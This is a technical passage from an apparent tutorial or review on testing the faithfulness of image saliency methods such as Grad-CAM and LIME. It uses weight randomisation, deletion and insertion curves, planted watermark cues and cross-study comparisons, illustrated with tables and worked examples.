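Such pictures resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby positions are active after the ReLU. The pattern of active positions is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out even when the filter is random.

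The crowd studies in the original Grad-CAM paper used Guided Grad-CAM, the variant that failed. Much of the appeal of the pictures that helped people may therefore have come from edges that any network would have produced.

The result also depends on how one compares the maps. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure, compares two maps patch by patch. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed high, close to those of the two methods that failed, although Adebayo and colleagues judged its maps sensitive to the weights. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies them by the pixel values. In its maps, the bird in one photograph remained recognisable after several stages. But the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when the comparison kept the signs of the values, and stayed high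 when it ignored them.

Anyone testing Grad-CAM should repeat the randomisation several times, because a single draw could suggest either that the map depends on what the randomised layers had learned or that it doesn't. Randomising only the layers above the chosen convolutional layer leaves the feature maps unchanged and alters only their weights. In the earlier two-unit example, A1 has an activation of 4 at the top left and A2 has 2 at the bottom right. If the new weights are 0.2 and 0.1, the rescaled map shows 1 at the top left and 0.25 at the bottom right, much like the original. If they are −0.1 and 0.3, the top left falls to 0 and the bottom right becomes the brightest cell.

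### Objections to the randomisation test

A good map could look the same for a trained network and a random one if the image contains only one thing to highlight, such as a handwritten digit. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients passed this test, and so did guided backpropagation, which highlighted the espresso when the network had learned the task and both photographs when the network was random.

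Yona and Greenfeld give example pictures but no numerical score, and they did not test Grad-CAM. Still, the pictures show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, which the original result seemed to rule out. A user can therefore run the randomisation test on photographs with several objects, where an outline of the main subject is not automatically the right answer.

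Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. One concerns the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the factor is about 0.5. If the maps are independent random noise, the covariance is 0 and so, very nearly, is the factor. A method that returned pure noise would therefore get an excellent score, and noisy methods such as plain gradients have an advantage over smooth ones.

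The other objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues observed this in a VGG-16. In a ResNet, whose "skip connections" carry signals around each layer, the class scores stayed correlated with the original scores after they randomised a layer.

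They also covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients on this test, which reverses their order in the randomisation test. This does not fully vindicate guided backpropagation, because most networks do use the main object, and a method that merely outlined it could also do well. But together with the espresso example, the result is enough reason to treat a failed randomisation test as a warning rather than proof that a method is unreliable.

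Some methods copy structure from the input image directly into the map. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran integrated gradients with and without its final multiplication by the input. Without the multiplication, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps was almost half as high. They recommend comparing the two versions to see how much of the visible structure comes from the image.

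Passing the test proves less than failing it. Random noise passes, and so does Grad-CAM, even though it can highlight a strip of the image that the network cannot use. A pass shows only that the map changes when the weights change, which is necessary for a faithful explanation but far from sufficient.

### LIME under the same test

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the randomisation test to LIME. Their networks were agents that chose moves in four video games from the screen, rather than image classifiers. For 1,000 screens from each game, they randomised the layers from the top down and compared the maps using rank correlation, SSIM and a measure of edge directions.

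LIME did well on rank correlation and SSIM, but the edges in its maps stayed very similar. Huber and colleagues think this is because LIME cuts a given screen into the same superpixels every time, so the boundaries between them appear in every map whatever their weights. Comparing the superpixels' weights is therefore a better test for LIME. Checking how large the weights are also helps, because software that always displays the top five superpixels will display five for a random network too.

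A perturbation method can fail this test even though it works from the network's outputs, which change when the weights are random. Noise Sensitivity, another method in the study, blurs a small circle and adds up the squared changes in all the outputs. Its maps changed little when the output layer was random. When Huber and colleagues instead measured only the change in the chosen move's score, the maps became far more sensitive to the weights.

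### Delete or restore pixels

If a heatmap ranks the regions of a photograph correctly, removing the most important ones first should quickly lower the probability the network assigns to the class. A deletion curve plots that probability as more pixels are removed. The area under the curve summarises the result in one number, and a lower area indicates a better ranking.

Suppose a network's confidence in "dog" is 0.9 for the intact photograph. The table shows how that confidence falls when the user deletes pixels in order of their heatmap ranking and in random order.

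| Pixels removed (%) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's order | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The area for each interval is the average of the confidences at its two ends times its width of 0.25, and the total area is the sum of these. For the heatmap's order, the total is 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.05) ≈ 0.23. If this were close to the area for a random order, the heatmap's ranking would be little better than chance.

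An insertion curve works in the opposite direction, starting from a fully altered image and restoring the most important pixels first, so a large area under the curve is good. Computing both curves is useful because each can miss an error that the other reveals. For example, an image might have four equal regions, of which only A and B matter, and the network might output either 0 or 1. One heatmap correctly ranks A and B first, while another ranks A first but B last.

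| How the network uses A and B | Measure | A and B ranked first | A first, B last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | deletion (lower is better) | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Either is enough | insertion (higher is better) | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| It needs both | deletion (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| It needs both | insertion (higher is better) | 0.625 | 0.125 |

A heatmap can highlight one region the network uses, A, and miss another, B. If either region is enough on its own, restoring A brings the output back to 1, so the insertion curve cannot show that the heatmap missed B. If the network needs both regions, deleting A reduces the output to 0, so the deletion curve cannot show that B was missed.

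### The sign-language study

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (August 2026), Ahmed and Syfullah report a full set of these measurements for Grad-CAM. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs and wanted to know whether it used the hand or the background. They used 200 images to test Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each cell's gradient separately. They replaced deleted pixels with a blurred copy.

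| Order of pixels | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Both methods clearly beat the random order, but Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM. Its sharper maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network used evidence from the wider area, which the sharper maps left out.

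Masking each image with its own heatmap produced a larger gap between the two methods. Confidence fell by an average of 97.4 per cent with Grad-CAM++ and 53.7 per cent with Grad-CAM. This measure penalises any compact map, because multiplying a photograph by such a map darkens nearly all of it. The areas under the deletion and insertion curves are better evidence, since they depend only on how the pixels rank in the heatmap.

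The random order is a weak baseline, though, because it scatters deletions across the whole image, while a Grad-CAM map removes solid patches. A stricter control would use the Grad-CAM map of a different photograph, which removes patches of a similar shape in places chosen for another image. If that map scored nearly as well, the method might only be finding the middle of the picture, where the subject usually is.

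The study also shows that a map with a good score may explain little. In five misclassified images, the maps for the correct sign and for the network's answer fell on the same hand. Ahmed and Syfullah concluded that the network had used the right region but confused two similar signs. The two signs it confused most often differed by a detail too fine for the 14 by 14 grid to show.

### The choice of fill

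Deletion and insertion are perturbation methods, so they have the same problem with unrealistic images as LIME, and the choice of fill for the missing pixels can change which explanation scores best.

Huber and colleagues measured this with insertion curves on their game-playing agents. They left out deletion because they considered it too similar to how perturbation methods make maps. The figures below are for Pac-Man and show the agent's score for its chosen move relative to that move's score on the intact screen. They can exceed 1 because the score is not a probability. For LIME, each column gives the best result from three segmentations.

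| Heatmap | Insertion area, black fill | Insertion area, random-pixel fill |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | close to a random map | 2.98 |
| LIME with black fill | 2.83 | 0.67 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

LIME scored about five times as high as a random map when the test used the same black fill as LIME, and lower than a random map when the test used a different fill. Changing the squares from black to grey reversed the result for occlusion. The scores varied widely between screens. The effect may also be smaller in photographs, because black is close to the background colour of most of these games. A test that uses LIME's own fill partly repeats the procedure that produced the explanation, so at least one other fill is necessary. If the ranking of methods changes with the fill, it is not a sound basis for choosing between them.

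To avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images, some researchers retrain it on photographs with the pixels an explanation marks as important removed, then check whether accuracy falls. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that this test can reject a correct explanation of the original network if the retrained one reaches the same accuracy using a different feature.

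### For LIME, measure the fit and repeat the run

The formula for R-squared, the measure of the surrogate's fit, is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i - \bar{f})^2}$$

where $f_i$ is the network's output for altered copy $i$, $g_i$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar{f}$ is the average output. If the network gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 for four copies and the surrogate predicts 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the squared errors add up to 0.04 and the total variation is 0.38, so R-squared is 0.89.

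The R-squared of a LIME surrogate should be calculated on new perturbed copies of the image, because a surrogate with many weights can fit the noise in its own samples. With 60 superpixels and 100 samples, ordinary least squares would reach an average R-squared of about 0.61 if the outputs were pure noise. With 1,000 samples, the average would be about 0.06. Making 200 extra copies and predicting their outputs without refitting the surrogate removes this inflation.

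No fixed value of R-squared separates a good surrogate from a bad one. The spread of the network's outputs is also worth reporting, because if the predicted probability stays between 0.97 and 0.99 whichever parts of the image LIME hides, even a perfect fit describes differences too small to matter.

The user should then repeat LIME with new random seeds, keeping the segmentation and all other settings the same. Suppose five runs give these weights:

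| Superpixel | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Fence | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

LIME's result for the face is stable. The fence's weight changes sign between runs, so the third run alone is not enough evidence to report its effect. More samples might settle the sign, but if they don't, the explanation should leave the fence out.

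Running LIME again with a different segmentation algorithm can reveal badly drawn segment boundaries, which new random seeds cannot. In the game Frostbite, Huber and colleagues' LIME maps had an average insertion area of 2.71 with one segmentation algorithm and 5.12 with another, for the same agent and fill.

A LIME explanation can have a good fit and stable weights even when the fill is poorly chosen. For example, filling white snow with its own average colour barely changes the image, so it doesn't test how much the model relies on the snow. Grad-CAM uses no random sampling, so getting the same map twice isn't evidence that the map is right.

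### Plant a cue

The most direct check is to test the explanation on a case built so that the right answer is known. For example, a user can train a network that has to rely on a particular part of the image, then see whether the explanation includes that part.

Adding a watermark to every photograph of one class is not enough, because the network might ignore the watermark and recognise the class anyway. Zhou, Booth and colleagues, who include one of LIME's developers, solved this by making the rest of the image useless:

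1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and assign the labels at random.
2. Alter a known region in every photograph with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark.
3. Train a network and confirm that it predicts the random labels in new photographs.
4. Make heatmaps and measure what share of their total value falls inside the known region.

Without the alteration, no network could be right more than about half the time on new photographs, so high accuracy proves that the network uses the altered region. That region must include everywhere a watermark could appear, because the network can also use the watermark's absence to classify a photograph.

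The researchers trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, using blur, changes in brightness or hue, noise, and watermarks. About 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. A good explanation of those networks should place nearly all its weight inside the altered region, but none of the five methods tested, including Grad-CAM and LIME, did so consistently. SHAP, which estimates the Shapley value of each part of the image, did best. When the altered region covered 40 per cent of the image, SHAP placed 69 per cent of its weight there on average.

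A map that spread its values evenly would have put 40 per cent of the total inside the region, so SHAP did find the region to some extent. Its values per pixel were about 3.3 times as high inside as outside. But 31 per cent of the total still fell on parts of the photograph that gave no information about the label, and a user who did not know about the alteration could easily have mistaken those parts for the reason.

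The methods often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME can hide a watermark and record the effect, but it cannot add one where there is none. Explanations of negative answers therefore need particular caution. Most methods also failed to highlight the watermark region more strongly as a network learned to rely on it during training.

Zhou and colleagues recommend such a "dry run" before explaining the real network. It should use the same architecture, explanation settings and kind of image, and a cue about as large and visible as the one the user fears. LIME may easily find a large watermark but miss a small code, because its segmentation might merge the code with the background.

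*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) varies how often a feature occurs with a class, so that the feature matters more to one network than to another, and checks whether the explanations reflect the difference. Some methods gave higher values to the less important features. Because the test compares networks, it doesn't require knowing exactly how important a feature is, but it cannot show what share of a map is wrong.

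A rehearsal may succeed partly because the user knows what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) questions whether explanations of this kind help practitioners find a misleading cue they do not already suspect. It mentions a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Such a cue may affect the whole image, leaving no particular region for a heatmap to mark.

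If the user already suspects a specific cue, such as a watermark, it is often better to test the real network directly. The user can add the watermark to some photographs, remove it from others and compare the predictions. This measures the watermark's effect without a heatmap and requires access only to the network's outputs.

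## What happened when the methods were run on the same networks

In the occlusion test described earlier, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM over 2,510 PASCAL photographs. The table compares this result with those for the other methods they tested.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP, which traces a class score back through the network | 0.220 |
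| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

The order supports their conclusion that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods, but the differences are small. On a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map apart from the ReLU, so the 0.046 gap between them probably comes mostly from the modified network that CAM needs. That gap is larger than Grad-CAM's 0.034 lead over c-MWP.

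A rank correlation of 0.254 is weak. Two methods that agreed on the most important of ten patches and ordered the other nine at random would have an average correlation of 0.27, and slight agreement across the whole image could produce the same figure. If the values in the two maps are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.254 means that the methods put a random pair of patches in the same order about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for guided backpropagation and 50 per cent for guessing.

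The first possibility would matter less to a user, who mainly wants to know the top regions, but an average correlation cannot distinguish between the two. It also cannot show which map is wrong when the maps differ. Researchers must also choose the patch size for occlusion. For one photograph, Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 on appearance, because it balanced sharpness and smoothness.

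### LIME and Grad-CAM on LEGO bricks

Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, compared the two methods directly. They trained a network similar to AlexNet, with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, to name the LEGO bricks in a photograph. Their dataset had about 1,600 photographs, each showing 1 to 10 bricks from a set of 85 types.

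In the trust test, ten people each answered ten questions. For each question, they saw a photograph with a Grad-CAM map and a LIME explanation, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that made them trust the system more. On average, 80 per cent chose Grad-CAM.

The participants also did not know what the network had predicted. Cian and colleagues withheld this so that correct predictions would not influence the choice, but as a result the participants could not check whether a map highlighted the brick in question. Their choices therefore measure which picture looked more convincing. Only ten people took part, and their preference may partly reflect the format, since they were comparing a smooth heatmap with a display of 40 superpixels.

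More trust was not clearly a good outcome either, because an explanation that made people trust this network more may have misled them. The network was right about 84.71 per cent of the individual labels. Since at most 10 of the 85 types appear in any photograph, a program that always answered "absent" would be right at least 88 per cent of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to the network, because the researchers deliberately penalised missed bricks more than false alarms, but they also describe the network as relatively untrained.

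Cian and colleagues found Grad-CAM more useful than LIME for diagnosis as well. Its maps sometimes covered the background, sometimes all the bricks together and sometimes exactly one, which suggested that the network often could not tell bricks apart. The researchers call their evaluation qualitative. They relied on their own impressions and did not measure faithfulness. They recommend using both methods.

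### Three methods on judgements of authenticity

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) ran Grad-CAM and two perturbation methods on six convolutional networks. The networks predicted how authentic 25 people had found each of 1,367 AI-generated images. The researchers kept each pre-trained network fixed and trained only a small set of new layers on top, ten times per network, with different random starting points and training images each time.

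One of the perturbation methods was LIME, which divided each image into up to 150 superpixels and made 1,200 altered copies, filling the hidden superpixels with the image's mean colour. The other was multi-scale pixel masking, a form of occlusion that centres black squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide on every pixel and averages the resulting drops in the predicted rating. This takes 150,528 forward passes for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

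| Comparison | Grad-CAM | LIME | Pixel masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between retrained versions of the same network | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0.76 to 0.88 | not measured |
| Overlap (IoU) of their top-ranked regions, strictest cut-off | 0.41 to 0.81 | 0.39 to 0.52 | not measured |
| Correlation between different networks | low to moderate | low | near zero, except 0.35 between two VGGs |

Grad-CAM's maps were the most repeatable, but the experiment's design favoured that result. Because the convolutional layers never changed, every retrained version combined the same feature maps, and only the weights on those maps could differ. Grad-CAM maps are also smooth, which raises correlations between them. LIME has a source of error that Grad-CAM lacks, because it relies on a surrogate model that only approximates the network. The surrogate's average R-squared ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 across the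 networks, so Re Depaolini and Hasson advise caution with the LIME maps.

The study's only figure for agreement between methods compares LIME with pixel masking, both of which work from altered images. It does not correlate Grad-CAM maps with LIME maps. The researchers averaged the predictions of all 60 trained versions and explained this combined predictor with both perturbation methods. LIME's surrogate reproduced the predictions fairly well, with an R-squared of 0.6 to 0.7, but its maps differed considerably from the pixel-masking maps, with a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6.

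The "non-identifiability" in the title means that the maps may not reveal what people noticed in the images. Suppose one network relies on badly drawn hands and another on impossible shadows, and the two flaws usually occur in the same images. Both networks would predict human ratings equally well, so the ratings could not show which flaw people had noticed. Similarly, in the experiment, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 predicted the ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.63, but agreement between the maps of different networks was generally weak.

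The two VGG networks had learned to recognise high-quality images, which people also tend to find authentic, instead of authenticity itself. Their predictions correlated with the authenticity ratings at 0.54 and 0.56, but the correlations fell to 0.01 and 0.03 once the researchers removed the part that ratings of image quality could explain.

These results don't show that Grad-CAM or LIME misrepresented a network, or which method is more faithful, because two networks can use different evidence, and faithful maps of them should then differ. Agreement between networks tests whether a map provides any information about the task or about human perception, and these maps mostly failed that test.

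### Two results that connect perturbations with gradients

Mathematical work has shown that some perturbation methods and some gradient methods compute nearly the same thing. One link is between LIME and integrated gradients. It extends the earlier formula for LIME's weights in a model that simply adds up pixel values multiplied by fixed coefficients. A convolutional network has no fixed coefficients, so Garreau and Mardaoui replace them with average gradients:

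$$\beta_j \approx \sum_{u \in J_j} (\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u)\, g_u$$

As before, the bracket is the difference between a pixel's values in the photograph and in the fill, and the sum covers superpixel $j$. The factor $g_u$ is the gradient at pixel $u$, averaged as the photograph is gradually blended into the filled image. Each term is therefore one pixel's integrated gradient. If a superpixel has two pixels that exceed the fill by 0.3 and 0.1, with average gradients of 2 and −1, its approximate weight is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

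The approximation works only if the network's output changes smoothly with the pixels and both methods use the same fill. It fails completely for a random forest, a model built from yes-or-no rules, because the forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, even though LIME can still find important superpixels.

For real networks, the link between LIME and integrated gradients has been observed but not proved. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five superpixels each method ranked most important, scoring the overlap by intersection over union (IoU). On small images, the score was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On 1,000 larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for Inception v3. A score of 0.43 corresponds to sharing about three superpixels out of five, and a random choice would score about 0.05. In large networks,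 then, the methods agree well above chance but only loosely. Where they do agree, using integrated gradients saves computation, because it needed 20 gradient calculations per photograph and LIME needed 1,000 forward passes.

The other link is exact but covers a less familiar version of LIME. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied C-LIME, which adds random noise to the input values instead of hiding superpixels. It then fits a linear model to the outputs. SmoothGrad, a gradient method, makes the same kind of noisy copies but averages their gradients. If both methods draw their noise from the same Gaussian distribution, their expected explanations are identical:

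$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \text{C-LIME}(x) = \Sigma^{-1}\,\text{cov}(a, f(a))$$

Here $a$ is a noisy copy of the input $x$, $f(a)$ is the model's output for it, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The right-hand side is the usual formula for the slopes of a fitted linear model. Stein's lemma shows that these slopes equal the average gradient when the noise is Gaussian.

A simple example makes this less surprising. For the function $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, with copies at 2 and 4, the outputs are 4 and 16, so a straight line through the two points has a slope of 6. The gradients at the two copies are 4 and 8, which average 6. With other functions, the slope and the average gradient usually differ when there are only two copies, and the equality holds in general only for the average over the whole Gaussian distribution.

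C-LIME also gives every copy the same sample weight and places no limit or penalty on the surrogate's weights. Ordinary LIME for images meets none of these conditions, because it switches whole superpixels on and off, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and restricts or shrinks the surrogate's weights. Agarwal and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data and on data from fields such as online shopping and finance.

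C-LIME and SmoothGrad can need very different amounts of computation even where they have the same expected result. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If C-LIME fits a separate weight to each one, it needs more than 150,528 noisy copies of the image to get a unique solution. SmoothGrad gets a gradient for every pixel from each copy. Agarwal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad converged with fewer copies than C-LIME in their experiments.

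Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, takes the C-LIME result to suggest that, on average, using perturbations or gradients makes no meaningful difference between methods. The theorem doesn't support a claim that broad, because it covers only one pair of methods under matching noise.

Neither result covers Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad both take gradients at the pixels and average them over many versions of the image. Grad-CAM uses one version, takes gradients at a late layer and averages them over the positions in that layer's grid. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect a Grad-CAM map to match a LIME explanation, and only measurements can show how often the two match.

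### Using maps to flag wrong predictions

A heatmap that doesn't fully explain a network could still be useful, for example if odd-looking maps reliably accompanied wrong answers. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it on 25,554 images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the findings the network reported were wrong, depending on the site.

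The researchers gave each map a score they call enrichment, which is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the chest region divided by the share of the image that the region covers. If the region covers half the image and contains 80 per cent of the map's value, the enrichment is 1.6. They then measured how often a correct finding scored higher than a wrong one. In the table, 1 means every correct finding scored higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. The LIME figures come from at most 500 images per site.

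| Score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Grad-CAM enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| LIME enrichment | 0.496 | 0.411 | 0.600 |

The network's own confidence did better than both Grad-CAM and LIME at every site. The two methods were at or below chance at the two American sites and moderately informative in Hanoi. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent success in Hanoi came from differences between types of finding, and within a single type its median score was 0.53.

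Combining enrichment with confidence did not help either. Chapagai and colleagues fitted the combination on data from NIH, where more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after adjusting for confidence. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed, so adding enrichment lowered the detection score by 0.023. Keeping only the half of the Hanoi findings with the highest confidence would have reduced the share of false findings from 56.6 to 42.1 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for the half with the highest enrichment.

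The two methods also differed in which maps were concentrated on the chest. The correlation between LIME's enrichment and that of Grad-CAM or SHAP was 0.06 to 0.45, compared with 0.66 to 0.79 between Grad-CAM and SHAP. Two maps can have the same enrichment and highlight different lungs, so even a high correlation would not mean that the maps matched.

The test involved no human readers, and a radiologist can see more in a map than one number captures. But the test does provide strong evidence against an automatic alarm based on whether the network "looked at the chest". The authenticity study supports this conclusion, since Re Depaolini and Hasson found no significant relationship between how consistent an image's Grad-CAM maps were and how wrong the predicted rating was.

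*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a smaller study with more encouraging results, used agreement among Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP as the warning signal. Predictions were right 73.8 per cent of the time when none of the three methods supported them and 89.5 per cent when all three did. Adding agreement to the network's confidence improved error detection by only 0.024 on the same scale as the table above, and the study is a pilot without external validation. Since the chest X-ray signal changed direction between hospitals, the malaria result needs testing at a second site before anyone relies on it. Pairs of maps had an average IoU of 0.58, and the study does not rank the methods by reliability.

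### Whether the explanations help people

A direct test of an explanation's usefulness is whether it helps people predict a network's decisions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment that compared participants who had learned about a model with explanations and participants who had learned without them. In a bias-detection task, participants who had seen Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad explanations made significantly better predictions than those who had seen none. The p-values were below 0.001 for Grad-CAM, 0.01 for occlusion and 0.034 for SmoothGrad.

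This is better evidence than a preference test, because the participants' answers could be right or wrong. It shows that both an internal method and a perturbation method can help, but not that Grad-CAM helps more than occlusion, since those p-values compare each method with no explanation. In a second task, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients stood out, but Grad-CAM did not. Occlusion's success supports LIME only indirectly, because LIME hides many regions at once and presents its results differently.

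*Conversational Explanations* (2025) tested both Grad-CAM and LIME. Participants saw five images on which three networks had made identical decisions, with explanations from one method, and had to pick the network that would be most accurate on new images. Guessing would be right a third of the time. However, the researchers had selected images for which the more accurate networks had more reasonable explanations. Success therefore shows that people can use such explanations to pick the best network, but not that better networks usually produce them. The researchers also selected the images separately for each method, so a difference in scores between Grad-CAM and LIME could come from the images.

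Evidence that explanations help people catch a network's errors is weaker still. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. Re Depaolini and Hasson cite an experiment by Boyd and colleagues in which explanations based on CAM did not change people's decisions about whether images were real or fake. Galinkin cites experiments in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random. None of these studies compares Grad-CAM with LIME, but they make it risky to assume that people will notice a misleading map.

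### Why Network Dissection has no place in these rankings

Network Dissection cannot be ranked on any of these measures because it does not explain single predictions. It produces no class-specific map that could be correlated with occlusion maps, and no output that could flag an individual wrong diagnosis. Its masks show where a unit was strongly active in an image, but they are the same whichever class one wants to explain. Scoring them as heatmaps would test the method on a task Bau and colleagues did not design it for.

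## When to choose a perturbation method and when to look inside

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, also argued more generally for explaining models from the outside. Their paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) gives five reasons: users can choose any model, any kind of explanation and any terms for the explanation, and they can easily switch between models and compare them. The paper argues against relying on inherently interpretable models, such as small decision trees or short lists of rules, rather than against Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM and Network Dissection, like LIME, explain an already trained network, so some of the five reasons do not count against them.

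### The five reasons, applied to Grad-CAM and Network Dissection

An interpretable model has to be simple enough for people to read, which can make it too inaccurate for images. Grad-CAM can explain a convolutional network without requiring it to be that simple, so LIME's ability to explain any model matters only to developers who want to use another kind. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on random forests, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour models, which lack the feature maps that Grad-CAM needs.

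Vision transformers are an intermediate case. They cut an image into patches and use "attention" to pass information between them. Grad-CAM can run on a transformer if the user arranges the patches' activations in a grid. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 explanation methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformer-family networks, using the same 1,000 photographs. The table shows, for four of the networks, how often a map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. A random pixel would do so about 60 per cent of the time.

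| Method | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) | Swin-B (%) | EfficientViT-B2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 98 | 93 | 100 | 55 |
| LIME | 94 | 87 | 86 | 90 |

EfficientViT has a 7 by 7 grid that Grad-CAM can use, but its type of attention mixes information from the whole image into every cell. Nishankar and colleagues think this is why the brightest point in Grad-CAM's heatmap is in the wrong place. LIME needed no adaptation and scored at least 80 per cent on all eight networks.

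This supports LIME less than it seems to, because the boxes are large and a bright pixel inside one does not prove that the network used the object. A stricter score measures the share of a map's total value that lies within the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM's share was 0.58 on ResNet-50 and 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2, compared with 0.18 for a random map. The researchers did not calculate this score for LIME. LIME's maps also changed more than Grad-CAM's on six of the eight networks when the photograph changed slightly.

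Being able to choose the kind of explanation matters because users differ. Some want the evidence for a prediction, and others want to know what would have changed it. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. An interpretable model fixes the form of its explanation in advance, whereas a user with access to a network's internals can run Grad-CAM, Network Dissection and LIME on the same network. A user who can see only the outputs has fewer options, and *Winsor-CAM* (2025) points out that perturbation methods give no insight into individual layers.

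LIME has an advantage over Grad-CAM because it lets the user choose how to divide the image, whether into superpixels, blocks of text or hand-drawn regions. Grad-CAM is limited to the cells of the network's grid, which are often 16 or 32 pixels wide, and the user cannot redraw them around a small logo. Network Dissection uses human terms, but only those in its labelled collection.

Switching networks is also easier with LIME, because a team can keep the same settings and display. With Grad-CAM, the team has to choose a layer in the new network, and such details can change the result. On ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues measured an average instability of 1.94 for Grad-CAM in their main experiment and 0.27 in a smaller rerun. They attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer. With Network Dissection, the team has to start again, because unit 246 in one network has no counterpart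 in the next.

LIME can present any two models in the same format, which makes them easier to compare. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain why two very different text classifiers both judged the sentence "This is not bad" positive. Each explanation was a bar chart of word weights. For one classifier, a neural network, the chart showed positive weights for both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together had produced the prediction. The shared format therefore hid an important part of how that classifier worked.

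Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, list the free choice of model and the ease of comparison as the two advantages of model-agnostic methods. They list long running times and explanations that vary with the sample as the disadvantages.

### Access, rules and direct observation

The simplest reason to use LIME on an image network is that neither Grad-CAM nor Network Dissection will run, for example when a remote service returns only outputs. An auditor who can demand the model file should usually do so to avoid this problem.

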